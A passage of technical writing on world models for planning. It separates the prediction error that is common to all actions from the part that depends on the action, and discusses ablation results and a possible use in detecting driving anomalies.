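LeWorldModel had a milder form of this problem when trained on PushT. Between the first and tenth passes through the data, the common error fell by 88% and the action-dependent error by only 22%, both measured relative to how much the real outcomes varied. The rank correlation for predicted futures rose from 0.056 to 0.188. By the end of training, the common part made up 68% to 89% of the error in five-step predictions on the four tasks. These shares depend on which actions one compares. In four other model families, with only four varied action sequences per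 start, the action-dependent part was larger in 15 of 16 cases.

The part of a prediction with the larger error isn't always the more important one for choosing actions. Min and colleagues took those four families and replaced one part of the prediction at a time with its true value. The common part was the larger source of error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the action-dependent part led to better choices of action, although it left more total error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel that carried out the chosen actions, correcting the common part worked better on PushT and Reacher.

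Their study was about planning, but the split could also help detect anomalies. If a car fails to slow down when the driver brakes on ice, the action has the wrong effect, so a predictor that doesn't use the brake input would be poorly suited to detecting the anomaly. Another car on the wrong side of the road is abnormal whatever the driver does. A detector may need accurate predictions of both kinds, and a single average error can't show whether both are accurate.

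The full test requires a simulator that can restart from exactly the same state. With recorded road video, one can compare only the original and edited continuations of the same first frames. This comparison is enough to test the encoder and the final score, but not to check the predicted effects of actions the driver didn't take.
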